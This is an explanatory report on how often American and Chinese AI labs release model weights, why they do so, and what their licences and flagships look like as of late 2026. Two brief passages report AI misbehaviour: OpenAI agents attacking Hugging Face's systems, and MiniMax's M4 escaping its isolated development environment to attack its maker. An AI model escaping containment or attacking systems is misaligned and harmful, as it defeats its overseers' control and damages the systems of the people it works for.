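# Open-weight releases by American and Chinese AI labs: how common they are, why labs make them, and what they mean for governance

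## What does it mean to release a model's weights, and what would make it standard practice?

An AI model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training. Most large American and Chinese AI labs have released at least one open-weight language model. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. Many of these labs also sell closed models, which people can use only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Labs differ in whether, how soon and on what terms they release their best model. Governments take an interest because a developer cannot take weights back once other people have copies.

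### What the weights are and what a downloader can do with them

A language model works by a long chain of arithmetic. Software cuts the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, where it multiplies and adds them using the weights. This produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish before training. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over trillions of tokens of example text, until the predictions improve. Later rounds of training turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them.

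Those numbers, also called parameters, hold nearly everything the model has learned. The program that does the arithmetic is short by comparison, so anyone who has the weights and a description of how the layers fit together has the working model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), but copying its weights costs about as much as copying any other very large file.

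A person who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine or on rented servers. Hospitals and banks can therefore use a model without sending their data to its developer, as NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out in a July 2024 report on open weights. A scientist can keep the exact version behind a published result, which *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (Dunivin, 2026) lists among the main attractions for research. Downloaders can also inspect the model's parameters directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that some research into how models represent facts or intentions needs this access, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

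Downloaders can also fine-tune the model, which means changing it by training it further on new data. This takes far less computing power and skill than training from scratch. It can teach a model a language its developer neglected or stop it from refusing requests. Finally, people can share the original or an altered copy. Much of this happens on Hugging Face, the website where most labs post their weights. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers, many of them individuals who compress or adapt a lab's model and upload the result, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022.

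Users of a closed model send inputs and receive outputs. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the service, but the developer keeps the weights and can log what customers do, close an account or retire the model. The developer also decides what the model will refuse, which affected Hugging Face when OpenAI agents attacked its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face first asked closed frontier models for help, but they declined because of their safeguards, so it turned to GLM, an open-weight model from Z.ai. RedMonk, a software analyst firm, describes the episode in its September 2026 survey, *How to Think About Open Weight Models*.

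A lab can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it cannot take them back. Hugging Face can delete a file, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual users, but anyone who already has the file can post it elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host to send a takedown request to. A lab also cannot fix a flaw in an open model for every user at once, as the operator of a closed model can. It can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

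### Size, hosting and distillation

Weights are of little use without hardware that can hold them. Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active per token, according to a release list by the software vendor Future AGI. The active count largely determines how much computation each token takes, but the model needs enough memory for all its parameters because the next token may use different ones. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than any personal computer can hold in memory. IBM's Granite models, which have 30 billion parameters or fewer, need 30 gigabytes or less at the same precision, so a good workstation can run them. Quantization, which stores each weight as a less precise number, shrinks a model further but somewhat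 reduces its quality.

Most people who use a very large open-weight model therefore go through a hosting provider, a company that runs such models on its own servers and sells access to them. For the user, this is much like using a closed service, except that several providers can offer the same model and the user can switch between them. Hosting also makes it easier to enforce the law. NTIA observed that large models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well a legal demand to take a model down would work.

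Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Because it requires only the outputs, an outsider can attempt it on a closed model without access to its weights. American labs have accused Chinese labs of doing this, usually calling it a breach of their terms of service. Labs also distil their own models. RedMonk gives the example of Google's Gemma, a small open-weight model distilled from the closed Gemini. This lets a lab release a useful model while keeping its best one on its own servers.

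### The range of access

Model releases range from closed to open, and Bengio and colleagues divide that range into seven levels. The examples shown here are theirs, except for the last, OLMo, which comes from the Open Source Initiative's list of models that met its definition. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to a model.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
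|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt a copy that the developer keeps | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
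| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | The same, for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) |

The table leaves out some arrangements. A lab can give weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages to larger and larger groups while it watches for problems. Under either arrangement, the model is not open-weight until the public can download its weights.

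The table also combines which parts a lab publishes with what its licence allows, although the two vary separately. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 share a row even though Meta attaches conditions to Llama that R1's licence does not contain. This difference matters less for controlling misuse than it seems to. Meta's terms forbid military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adapted Llama anyway. A developer that runs a model as a service can refuse a request, but after releasing the weights it can only go to court, if it can find the user. This is a good reason to define an open-weight model by whether the public can download it and to treat the licence as a separate question.

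### Why most open models are not open source

Companies often describe open-weight models as "open source", a term programmers have long used for software whose source code anyone may read, change and share. The Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licences, published version 1.0 of a definition for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To have those freedoms, they must receive what a developer would want in order to change the system, namely the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information" (enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system).

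The data requirement is the one most labs fail to meet. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data they may legally redistribute, say where to get data that is public or that others can buy, and describe in detail data they cannot share, such as medical records. When volunteers tried the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, carried incompatible terms or both. The Initiative cautions that these results are not certifications.

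Newer models have done no better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none supplies the data information required by the Initiative's definition of open-source AI. (The ten points Mozilla prints beside the count come from the Initiative's older definition for software.) The result depends on which releases count as notable, since models with published data do exist. In August 2026, the first five entries in the European Open Source AI Index, which scores data, weights, code, documentation and licences separately, were YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university; Apertus, from a Swiss public consortium; BLOOMZ, from a volunteer research project; OLMo, from a non-profit institute; and SmolLM, from Hugging Face. None of these developers is competing to build the world's best model, and the labs that are have reasons not to disclose their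 data, since doing so can give away a commercial advantage or expose them to copyright and privacy claims.

In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the Open Source Initiative found that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's data carried a licence it had approved, but added that this did not mean they met its definition of open source AI. Such a licence gives people legal permission to change a model's weights, but no information about how those weights were produced.

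Some critics think the definition is too loose. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, called it "terrible" because it allows secret training data, which he considers a neural network's source code. The Initiative answers that developers don't usually need the raw data to modify a trained model, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a niche of systems trained on freely shareable data. Most releases from the large labs already fail the existing definition, so the dispute hardly affects them.

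### When a frequent practice becomes a norm

RedMonk tracks 96 models and counts 51% of them as open in some fashion. This does not show that release is standard practice. A count of models is weak evidence of what most labs do, since one lab may publish twenty small models, and it is even weaker evidence of why labs publish.

Philosophers reserve the word "norm" for practices that people follow partly because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes norms as resting on "self-fulfilling expectations". For example, security researchers customarily give a software maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a researcher who publishes at once will have to justify it to colleagues. Data centres also cluster near cheap electricity, but that isn't a norm, because firms choose those sites for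 their own reasons and nobody demands an explanation from one that builds elsewhere. On this reading, a release norm is a regular practice that labs expect of one another, so that a lab that departs from it has to explain why. If each lab releases weights only because it is profitable, the practice will last only while it remains profitable.

Expectations are hard to observe from outside, but conduct is not. Five questions break "standard practice" into parts that evidence can settle:

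1. Does nearly every lab release something? One set of downloadable weights is enough, whatever its size.
2. Does the lab release its flagship, meaning the most capable model it offers at the time?
3. Does it release soon after launch? The clock runs from the day people can first use the model to the day they can download it. A promise does not stop it, and Mozilla's chart of leading models needs a separate label for weights "promised, not shipped".
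4. Are the terms permissive? A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows commercial use, changes and redistribution with few conditions.
5. Can users count on the next release? OpenAI opened GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025, so its past releases have been a poor guide to its next one.

The answers can differ, especially for the first two questions. For example, in 2024 NTIA listed Meta, Google, Microsoft and others as developers that had released weights, ["though not always their most advanced models"].

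Suppose that Larkfield AI launches Larkfield Large in January, a two-trillion-parameter model that customers can reach only through its service. In March it distils a 20-billion-parameter model from Large, called Larkfield Small, and publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 on the day it announces the model. In September it replaces Large with a stronger model, also closed. A survey of labs that release weights will include Larkfield, and its timing and terms for Small look excellent. But Larkfield has not released the weights of either flagship, and it has said nothing about a successor to Small, so users cannot count on one.

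Suppose a rival publishes an open-weight model in June that matches the score Large reached in January. The lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it, is five months, and Larkfield's own release did not shorten it. If every lab behaved as Larkfield does, a survey would find that all of them release weights, but the public could not download any model at the frontier, the level of the world's best models.

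## How did American and Chinese labs come to release weights between 2019 and 2025?

OpenAI published the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1, in 2018. It departed from that practice in February 2019, when it held back its next model, GPT-2, and explained why at length. Over the following six years, OpenAI stopped publishing its language models' weights, Meta and several Chinese labs began publishing theirs, and OpenAI then resumed. In some cases an executive has said that a rival's release changed the company's plans, but in others the only evidence of influence is the order of the releases.

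### OpenAI withholds GPT-2 and closes GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. Its text was coherent enough that OpenAI feared people would use it for misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called this an experiment and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss "publication norms", as researchers in biotechnology and computer security had done.

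In May OpenAI chose a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for misuse in between. It released a version with 345 million parameters, up from 117 million in February, and let selected partners study the two largest versions privately. OpenAI justified the May release partly by saying that many others could already train a model that good. Even in this first case, then, the decision depended partly on what other developers could do, though OpenAI named no particular rival. In August OpenAI judged the staged process worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review, and in November it published the full model. OpenAI (2024) later said it had done so because it had seen no significant misuse.

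In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API instead of repeating the process, and it gave three reasons (OpenAI, 2020). Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large that few organisations could run them, so an API would reach more small businesses than a download would. OpenAI could also cut off a customer who misused the API, but it could not withdraw a model it had published.

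Of OpenAI's reasons, only the worry about misuse carried over from GPT-2. The need for revenue was new, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that some observers think labs became secretive just as their models became worth selling. Safety and revenue both favoured an API, so it is hard to tell from OpenAI's explanation which mattered more. The argument about model size has weakened since then because hosting providers now run very large open models.

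Much of the industry also kept its language models closed after GPT-3. Björkegren gives no evidence that the other labs were copying OpenAI, and those labs had the same commercial reasons to sell access. OpenAI continued to publish the weights of some other kinds of model, such as CLIP, which matches images to text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

### Meta opens Llama, and Chinese labs build on it

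Meta announced its language model Llama on 24 February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It published the code and training details but gave the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. On 3 March someone leaked the weights, and Meta at first tried to stop copies from spreading. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download.

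The leak may have pushed Meta towards open release. Vetting applicants achieves little once the weights are circulating, and the many variants that developers built showed strong demand. But this is an inference from the dates given by Björkegren, who cites no statement from Meta that the leak changed its plans. Meta may have intended to open the second version all along.

Meta kept releasing weights as its models grew. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, included a version with 405 billion parameters, and Llama 4 followed in April 2025. In 2024 Meta announced that people had downloaded Llama models nearly 350 million times. Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google also published open-weight models after Llama appeared, and large open releases became familiar in the West. Llama certainly influenced its fine-tuned variants, since they contain Meta's weights. Its influence on labs that trained and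 published their own models is much less certain, because the only evidence is that their releases came after Llama.

Chinese labs were among those that built on Llama. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. After ChatGPT came out a month later, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the labs that scrambled to respond began with Llama and its architecture. A lab could fine-tune Meta's weights on Chinese text, or it could copy Llama's arrangement of layers and train its own weights, which spared it many of the experiments needed to find a working design.

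This explains how some Chinese labs got started quickly, but not why they released their own models' weights. Several were releasing weights well before DeepSeek became famous. Meinhardt and colleagues' list of notable releases includes DeepSeek-V2 from May 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen2 and Z.ai's GLM-4 from that June.

### DeepSeek releases V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, its licence limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token.

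DeepSeek published a technical report two days later. It also distilled R1 into smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, starting from Qwen models and Llama models that Meta had released earlier. The smallest could run on a laptop, so people could try R1's style of reasoning without a data centre.

On 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more market value in a single day than any US-listed company had before. Investors seem to have reacted mainly to cost. Fortune (2025) wrote in March that R1 appeared to match the best chatbots at a fraction of their development cost, and cheaper development might reduce chip sales. The open weights helped make R1's performance believable because anyone with enough hardware could check how well it worked and what it cost to run, though not what DeepSeek had spent on training it.

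There is some evidence that financial markets react differently to open and closed releases. Björkegren examined US government bonds around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one, measured over 15 trading days on either side. Chinese open releases did not differ meaningfully from the others. But the sample is small, and he acknowledges that the release dates may coincide with unrelated market movements. The result also concerns bonds, so it doesn't establish why Nvidia's shares fell.

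In *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, Gordon (2025) describes a rush of releases by rival Chinese labs after R1, most of them open. Alibaba was already publishing weights before R1, so R1 cannot explain why it started. R1 may have affected Alibaba's license terms, since Meinhardt and colleagues think the success of permissively licensed models put pressure on other developers to open theirs. The earliest Moonshot release they list came on 22 February 2025, a month after R1. That is little time to train and prepare a model, so Moonshot had probably begun the work before R1, though this doesn't show why it decided to publish.

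Labs may also have decided independently to release weights because they were in the same position. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a conference in July 2025 that a leading lab can sell access to its models at a premium, so it has little reason to give them away. A lab that can't compete at the frontier can use an open release to show how advanced it is. If Toner is right, some of the labs that followed DeepSeek might have released weights without its example.

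### Baidu abandons closed models

The search company Baidu is a clearer case, because its chief executive, Robin Li, said publicly that DeepSeek had influenced him. Li was among the strongest Chinese advocates of closed models. Baidu launched one of China's first ChatGPT-style chatbots in early 2023, based on its Ernie models, but struggled to win users, and chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot overtook Ernie in popularity.

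In February 2025, less than a month after R1, Baidu announced that it would open its next generation of models from June and stop charging for its premium chatbot from April. Robin Li said on an earnings call that DeepSeek had taught Baidu that opening a model "can greatly help adoption", ThePrint reported. On the same call, he also attributed the decision to confidence in Baidu's technological lead, according to TMTPost (Li, 2025).

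That confidence is hard to reconcile with Ernie's loss of users. His remark about DeepSeek is more believable, since he was crediting a competitor and contradicting his earlier argument. Even so, Baidu's weak position had given it a reason to change before R1 existed, and it then saw a possible remedy in DeepSeek's success.

On 30 June 2025 Baidu released ten Ernie 4.5 models on Hugging Face, ranging from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters. South China Morning Post's *Baidu the latest to join open-source movement with Ernie 4.5 models* (2025) described the release as a U-turn, and The Decoder reports that the licence is Apache 2.0. Baidu had offered Ernie 4.5, its flagship, through its own service since mid-March, about three and a half months before it released the weights.

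### OpenAI returns to open weights

In March 2024 OpenAI was still defending its decision to keep its flagship models closed. It told NTIA that it had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had held the weights.

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing model weights. In a reply preserved by the blogger Simon Willison, Altman said that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history here". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority. When another user asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans, Altman called R1 a very good model and said that OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says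 OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He did not say that DeepSeek had caused the rethink, so only the timing and context of his remarks link the two.

In March Altman said that an open-weight model was coming. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, gave Fortune (2025) an explanation that did not depend on DeepSeek. He thought value was moving from models to the systems that companies build with them. An open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API.

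OpenAI delayed the release several times for further safety testing and refinement, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*. The testing included fine-tuning the larger model for misuse, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the Apache 2.0 license. OpenAI's own measurements in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) put the larger model close to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, on the main reasoning tests. The larger model could run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Two days later, OpenAI launched its flagship, GPT-5, and did not release its weights.

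Altman gave a geopolitical reason for the release. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years so it can stop* (Goldman, 2025), he said he was excited for the world to build on an "open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". OpenAI likewise wrote that American open-weight models would help expand "democratic AI rails". This language suited the US government, whose AI Action Plan had endorsed open models in July.

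Altman was more direct later that month, when he spoke to reporters at or after a dinner on 14 August, according to Buntz (2025), *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China as grid strains*. He said that without an OpenAI release, the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances* quotes him saying that this "loomed large" in the decision but "wasn't the only" factor.

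This is the most direct evidence that Chinese releases influenced an American lab. Altman was speaking after the fact, and his explanation makes a commercial decision sound patriotic, since OpenAI also loses business if developers build on a competitor's models. But he had little to gain by admitting that Chinese labs influenced him, and his account fits what he said in January. The timing fits DeepSeek better than Moonshot's Kimi K2, which NDTV also names as an influence. Moonshot released K2 in July, four months after Altman announced an open model, so K2 could have strengthened OpenAI's resolve but could not have prompted the plan.

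OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with the Chinese models it was meant to compete with. According to Goldman, the company said at the launch briefing that it was confident in the comparisons with its own models and would leave further testing to others.

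## Which labs release weights at the end of 2026, and which models do they keep closed?

By December 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba had all released the weights of some models but kept their flagships closed. Anthropic had released none. Amazon had just released the weights of a 1.1-trillion-parameter model that is probably its best.

The table covers eighteen labs as of early December 2026, with the American labs first. Brackets give a model's release date and parameter count in billions (B) or trillions (T), where known. "Unclear" means it is not known whether the public can download the flagship.

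| Lab | Latest confirmed open-weight model | Flagship, or its series | Flagship's weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025; about 120B) | GPT-6 Astra | No |
| Anthropic | None | Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Google | Gemma series | Gemini 4 Argon | No |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open (15 October 2026; 816B, 42B active) | Muse Wonder Full | No |
| Amazon | Ergo (1 December 2026; 1.1T, 55B active) | Ergo | Yes |
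| Microsoft | Phi series | MAI series | Unclear |
| xAI | Older Grok models | Grok series | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Nemotron series | Nemotron series | Probably |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | Inkling series | Probably |
| DeepSeek | V series | V series | Probably |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B (4 December 2026; 35B, 3B active) | Qwen4-Max (2.4T, 71B active) | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July 2026; 2.8T, 104B active) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unclear |
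| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (summer 2026) | GLM-5.4 | Unclear |
| MiniMax | Earlier M-series models | M4 (2.74T, 66B active) | Promised |
| Tencent | Earlier Hunyuan models | Hy4 | Unclear |
| Xiaomi | MiMo series | MiMo series | Unclear |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 (June 2025; up to 424B) | Ernie series | Unclear |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS (August 2025; 36B) | Doubao series | Unclear |

Alibaba's own pages confirm that it released the weights of the models listed here, and press reports of the launches support the rows for Meta, Amazon and MiniMax. Several other rows depend on RedMonk's survey from early September, and labs may have released more since then.

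### Meta closes Muse Spark, then opens a later version

Llama made Meta the best-known American publisher of weights, but Meta was already withholding some weights before it dropped the Llama name. It announced a very large Llama 4 model called Behemoth and never released it. In April 2026 it launched Llama's successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model. According to RedMonk, Meta described Muse Spark as "not suitable for open sourcing" but later promised to open it.

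Meta began its return to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that it distilled from Muse Spark and announced in early August. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* dates the release to August, but RedMonk writes that Meta announced Glimmer with weights "coming soon" and then announced a newer version before publishing them. Both accounts can be right if Meta published the weights some days or weeks after the announcement.

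On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active per token, and a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. Developers can get the weights from Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026).

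Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that Meta built Muse Spark Open from Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the model it kept closed in April, and added safety training for use outside its own services. Meta cannot filter requests to a downloaded copy, so any safeguard has to be in the weights.

Meta says the model can run on two Mac Studio computers with Apple's M5 Ultra chip. Each can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory, so the pair has about a terabyte, enough for the 816 gigabytes that the weights need at one byte per parameter. A company could easily afford this equipment, though it is expensive for one person. Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would need almost three such pairs.

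By then Muse Spark was no longer Meta's best model. Earlier in October, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, which it sells through an API and subscriptions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. A stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, has no public API. Only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming service, can use it, reportedly on plans costing $50 or $200 a month, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*.

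Meta therefore restricts its better models more tightly. Anyone can download Muse Spark Open. Developers can build Muse Wonder into their software but cannot see its weights, and they can use Muse Wonder Full only inside Meta's own product. Meta now releases far larger models than Glimmer, but it still keeps its best one closed, like the invented lab Larkfield in the first section.

### Amazon releases Ergo

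Amazon introduced Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December at re:Invent, the annual conference of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon already offered more than 100 open-weight models through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, but Ergo is the first it built from scratch, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion at a time. Amazon's own licence lets people run, alter and redistribute it, subject to an acceptable-use policy.

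A year earlier, at the same conference, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, had seemed to rule out a release like Ergo. RedMonk quotes him telling analysts, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." He was talking about the economics of open models in general, not stating a formal policy. Amazon now says customers asked for a competitive open model from an American company.

Ergo passes the second test, that a lab releases its flagship, only if Amazon has no better model. Peter DeSantis, the AWS executive who presented it, said Ergo was "not quite as good as the latest generation of closed-weight models". He was comparing it with the whole market, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Ergo beat those two companies' previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on tasks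 drawn from Amazon's own businesses.

Amazon has also sold its own closed models, called Nova. Neither Gillin nor Mzekandaba compares them with Ergo, so Ergo's status as the flagship is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because Amazon included Ergo in its main keynote and would have had little reason to leave out a stronger model of its own.

Ergo and Muse Spark Open also changed what an American open-weight model typically looks like. In September RedMonk observed that Chinese labs tended to release large models of at least 70 billion parameters, while American labs tended to release smaller ones that customers could run on their own hardware, such as gpt-oss, Glimmer, Gemma and IBM's Granite. Within three months Meta and Amazon had each released a model with more than 800 billion parameters.

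### Other American labs

Nvidia and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had released large models earlier. RedMonk names their models, Nemotron and Inkling, as rare exceptions to the rule that the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese. Both companies probably pass the second test, since these are the language models each is best known for. In December, Alibaba compared one of its own models with Inkling2 Mini, which shows that Thinking Machines has since begun a second generation.

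OpenAI and Google release the weights of models well below their best. OpenAI's latest confirmed open-weight language model is gpt-oss, from August 2025, though its closed models have since advanced from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Google keeps Gemini closed and releases the smaller Gemma models. Microsoft has released the weights of its small Phi models. xAI has released the weights of older Grok models after newer ones replaced them.

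Anthropic has not released the weights of any of its models, citing safety. France's Mistral AI has published the weights of models such as Mixtral but has sold some others only as a service.

### Alibaba opens one flagship and closes the next

Alibaba's Qwen team, which builds the models of the same name, lists twelve open releases between 16 February and 14 August 2026. They range from 0.8 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 2.4 trillion. Alibaba reserves the label Max for its top tier.

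Writers disagree about whether the Max models used to be open. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the new model with "earlier Qwen flagships", suggesting that Alibaba normally released their weights. But The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reported in September 2025 that Qwen3-Max was closed. RedMonk says that Alibaba opened a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and put a related 2.4-trillion-parameter model under more restrictive terms.

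On 3 August 2026 Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max through its API and scheduled the weights for the following week. Qwen's list dates their release to 12 August, under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which gives the total and active parameters (2.4 trillion and 95 billion). In the description published with the weights, Qwen wrote that Qwen3.8 "brings a Qwen-Max-class model to open release" for the first time. The earlier Max models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max, were therefore closed, and Stan's contrast holds for only one earlier flagship.

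Qwen3.8-27B, released two days later, is a separate, much smaller model with more permissive terms. Only the flagship, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, counts for the second test.

Part of the confusion may come from large Qwen models outside the Max tier. In February, for example, Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, bigger than most labs' open models. Someone who mistook Alibaba's largest downloadable model for its flagship would conclude that its flagships had usually been open.

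Even in August, people who downloaded the weights got less than Alibaba's customers did. Qwen describes the hosted Qwen3.8-Max as "based on" the published model, with more features. The hosted version accepts images, can answer without first writing out its reasoning, has built-in tools and handles one million tokens by default. The downloadable version accepts only text, always reasons before it answers and handles about 262,000 tokens unless the user extends it. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a newsletter article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, also notes that the downloadable version can't process images. For programming or document work, the downloadable version provides most of the flagship's value. A company that wants to process photographs or video needs Alibaba's service or another model.

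Qwen reports its benchmark results under the name of the hosted product. These results probably indicate fairly well how the downloadable weights perform on text tasks, but anyone planning to rely on the weights should test them separately.

Alibaba put Qwen4-Max on general sale on 16 November, five days after a limited preview began, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The model has the same total size as its predecessor and accepts images and video as well as text. It uses 71 billion parameters for each token, a quarter fewer than its predecessor, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). Alibaba did not release the weights. The 96 days between 12 August and 16 November are therefore the only period so far in which the public could download a text version of the best model Alibaba had on general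 sale.

Alibaba did promise that smaller models would be available soon, according to the Bloomberg report carried by the Straits Times as *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. TecAdmin noted that Alibaba had given no names, sizes, licence or date, so developers could not yet tell whether the open Qwen4 models would suit them.

Alibaba released the first one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, under the Apache 2.0 licence on 4 December, 18 days after the flagship. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local use, coding and long inputs. *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a quantized version can run on a single graphics card.

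The 35B in the name stands for 35 billion parameters, although Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model lists 57 billion. Qwen4-Max is more than forty times as large by either figure. Qwen had earlier released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 125 billion parameters that it called a preview of Qwen4's architecture, as Willison noted. Alibaba is thus willing to share its latest design and its latest small models, but it has stopped, at least for now, sharing the weights of the largest model trained with that design.

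By December, Alibaba and Meta each had a closed flagship and a recent open-weight model below it. In September, Alibaba's top model had been open, while Meta's was already closed. Meta's open model was much larger, with 816 billion parameters to Alibaba's 35 billion.

### Other Chinese labs

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, announced M4 on 3 December. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active per token. Customers can already use it through MiniMax's API and subscriptions, but its weights are not yet public. MiniMax hopes to publish them within a few weeks, after internal and external safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026).

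If MiniMax does release M4's weights, they may not be those of the most capable version. During development, the model broke out of the isolated environment meant to contain it and attacked MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax then reduced some of the public version's hacking abilities. It plans to offer a separate Cyber edition, which would be better at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to security research institutions that meet its requirements.

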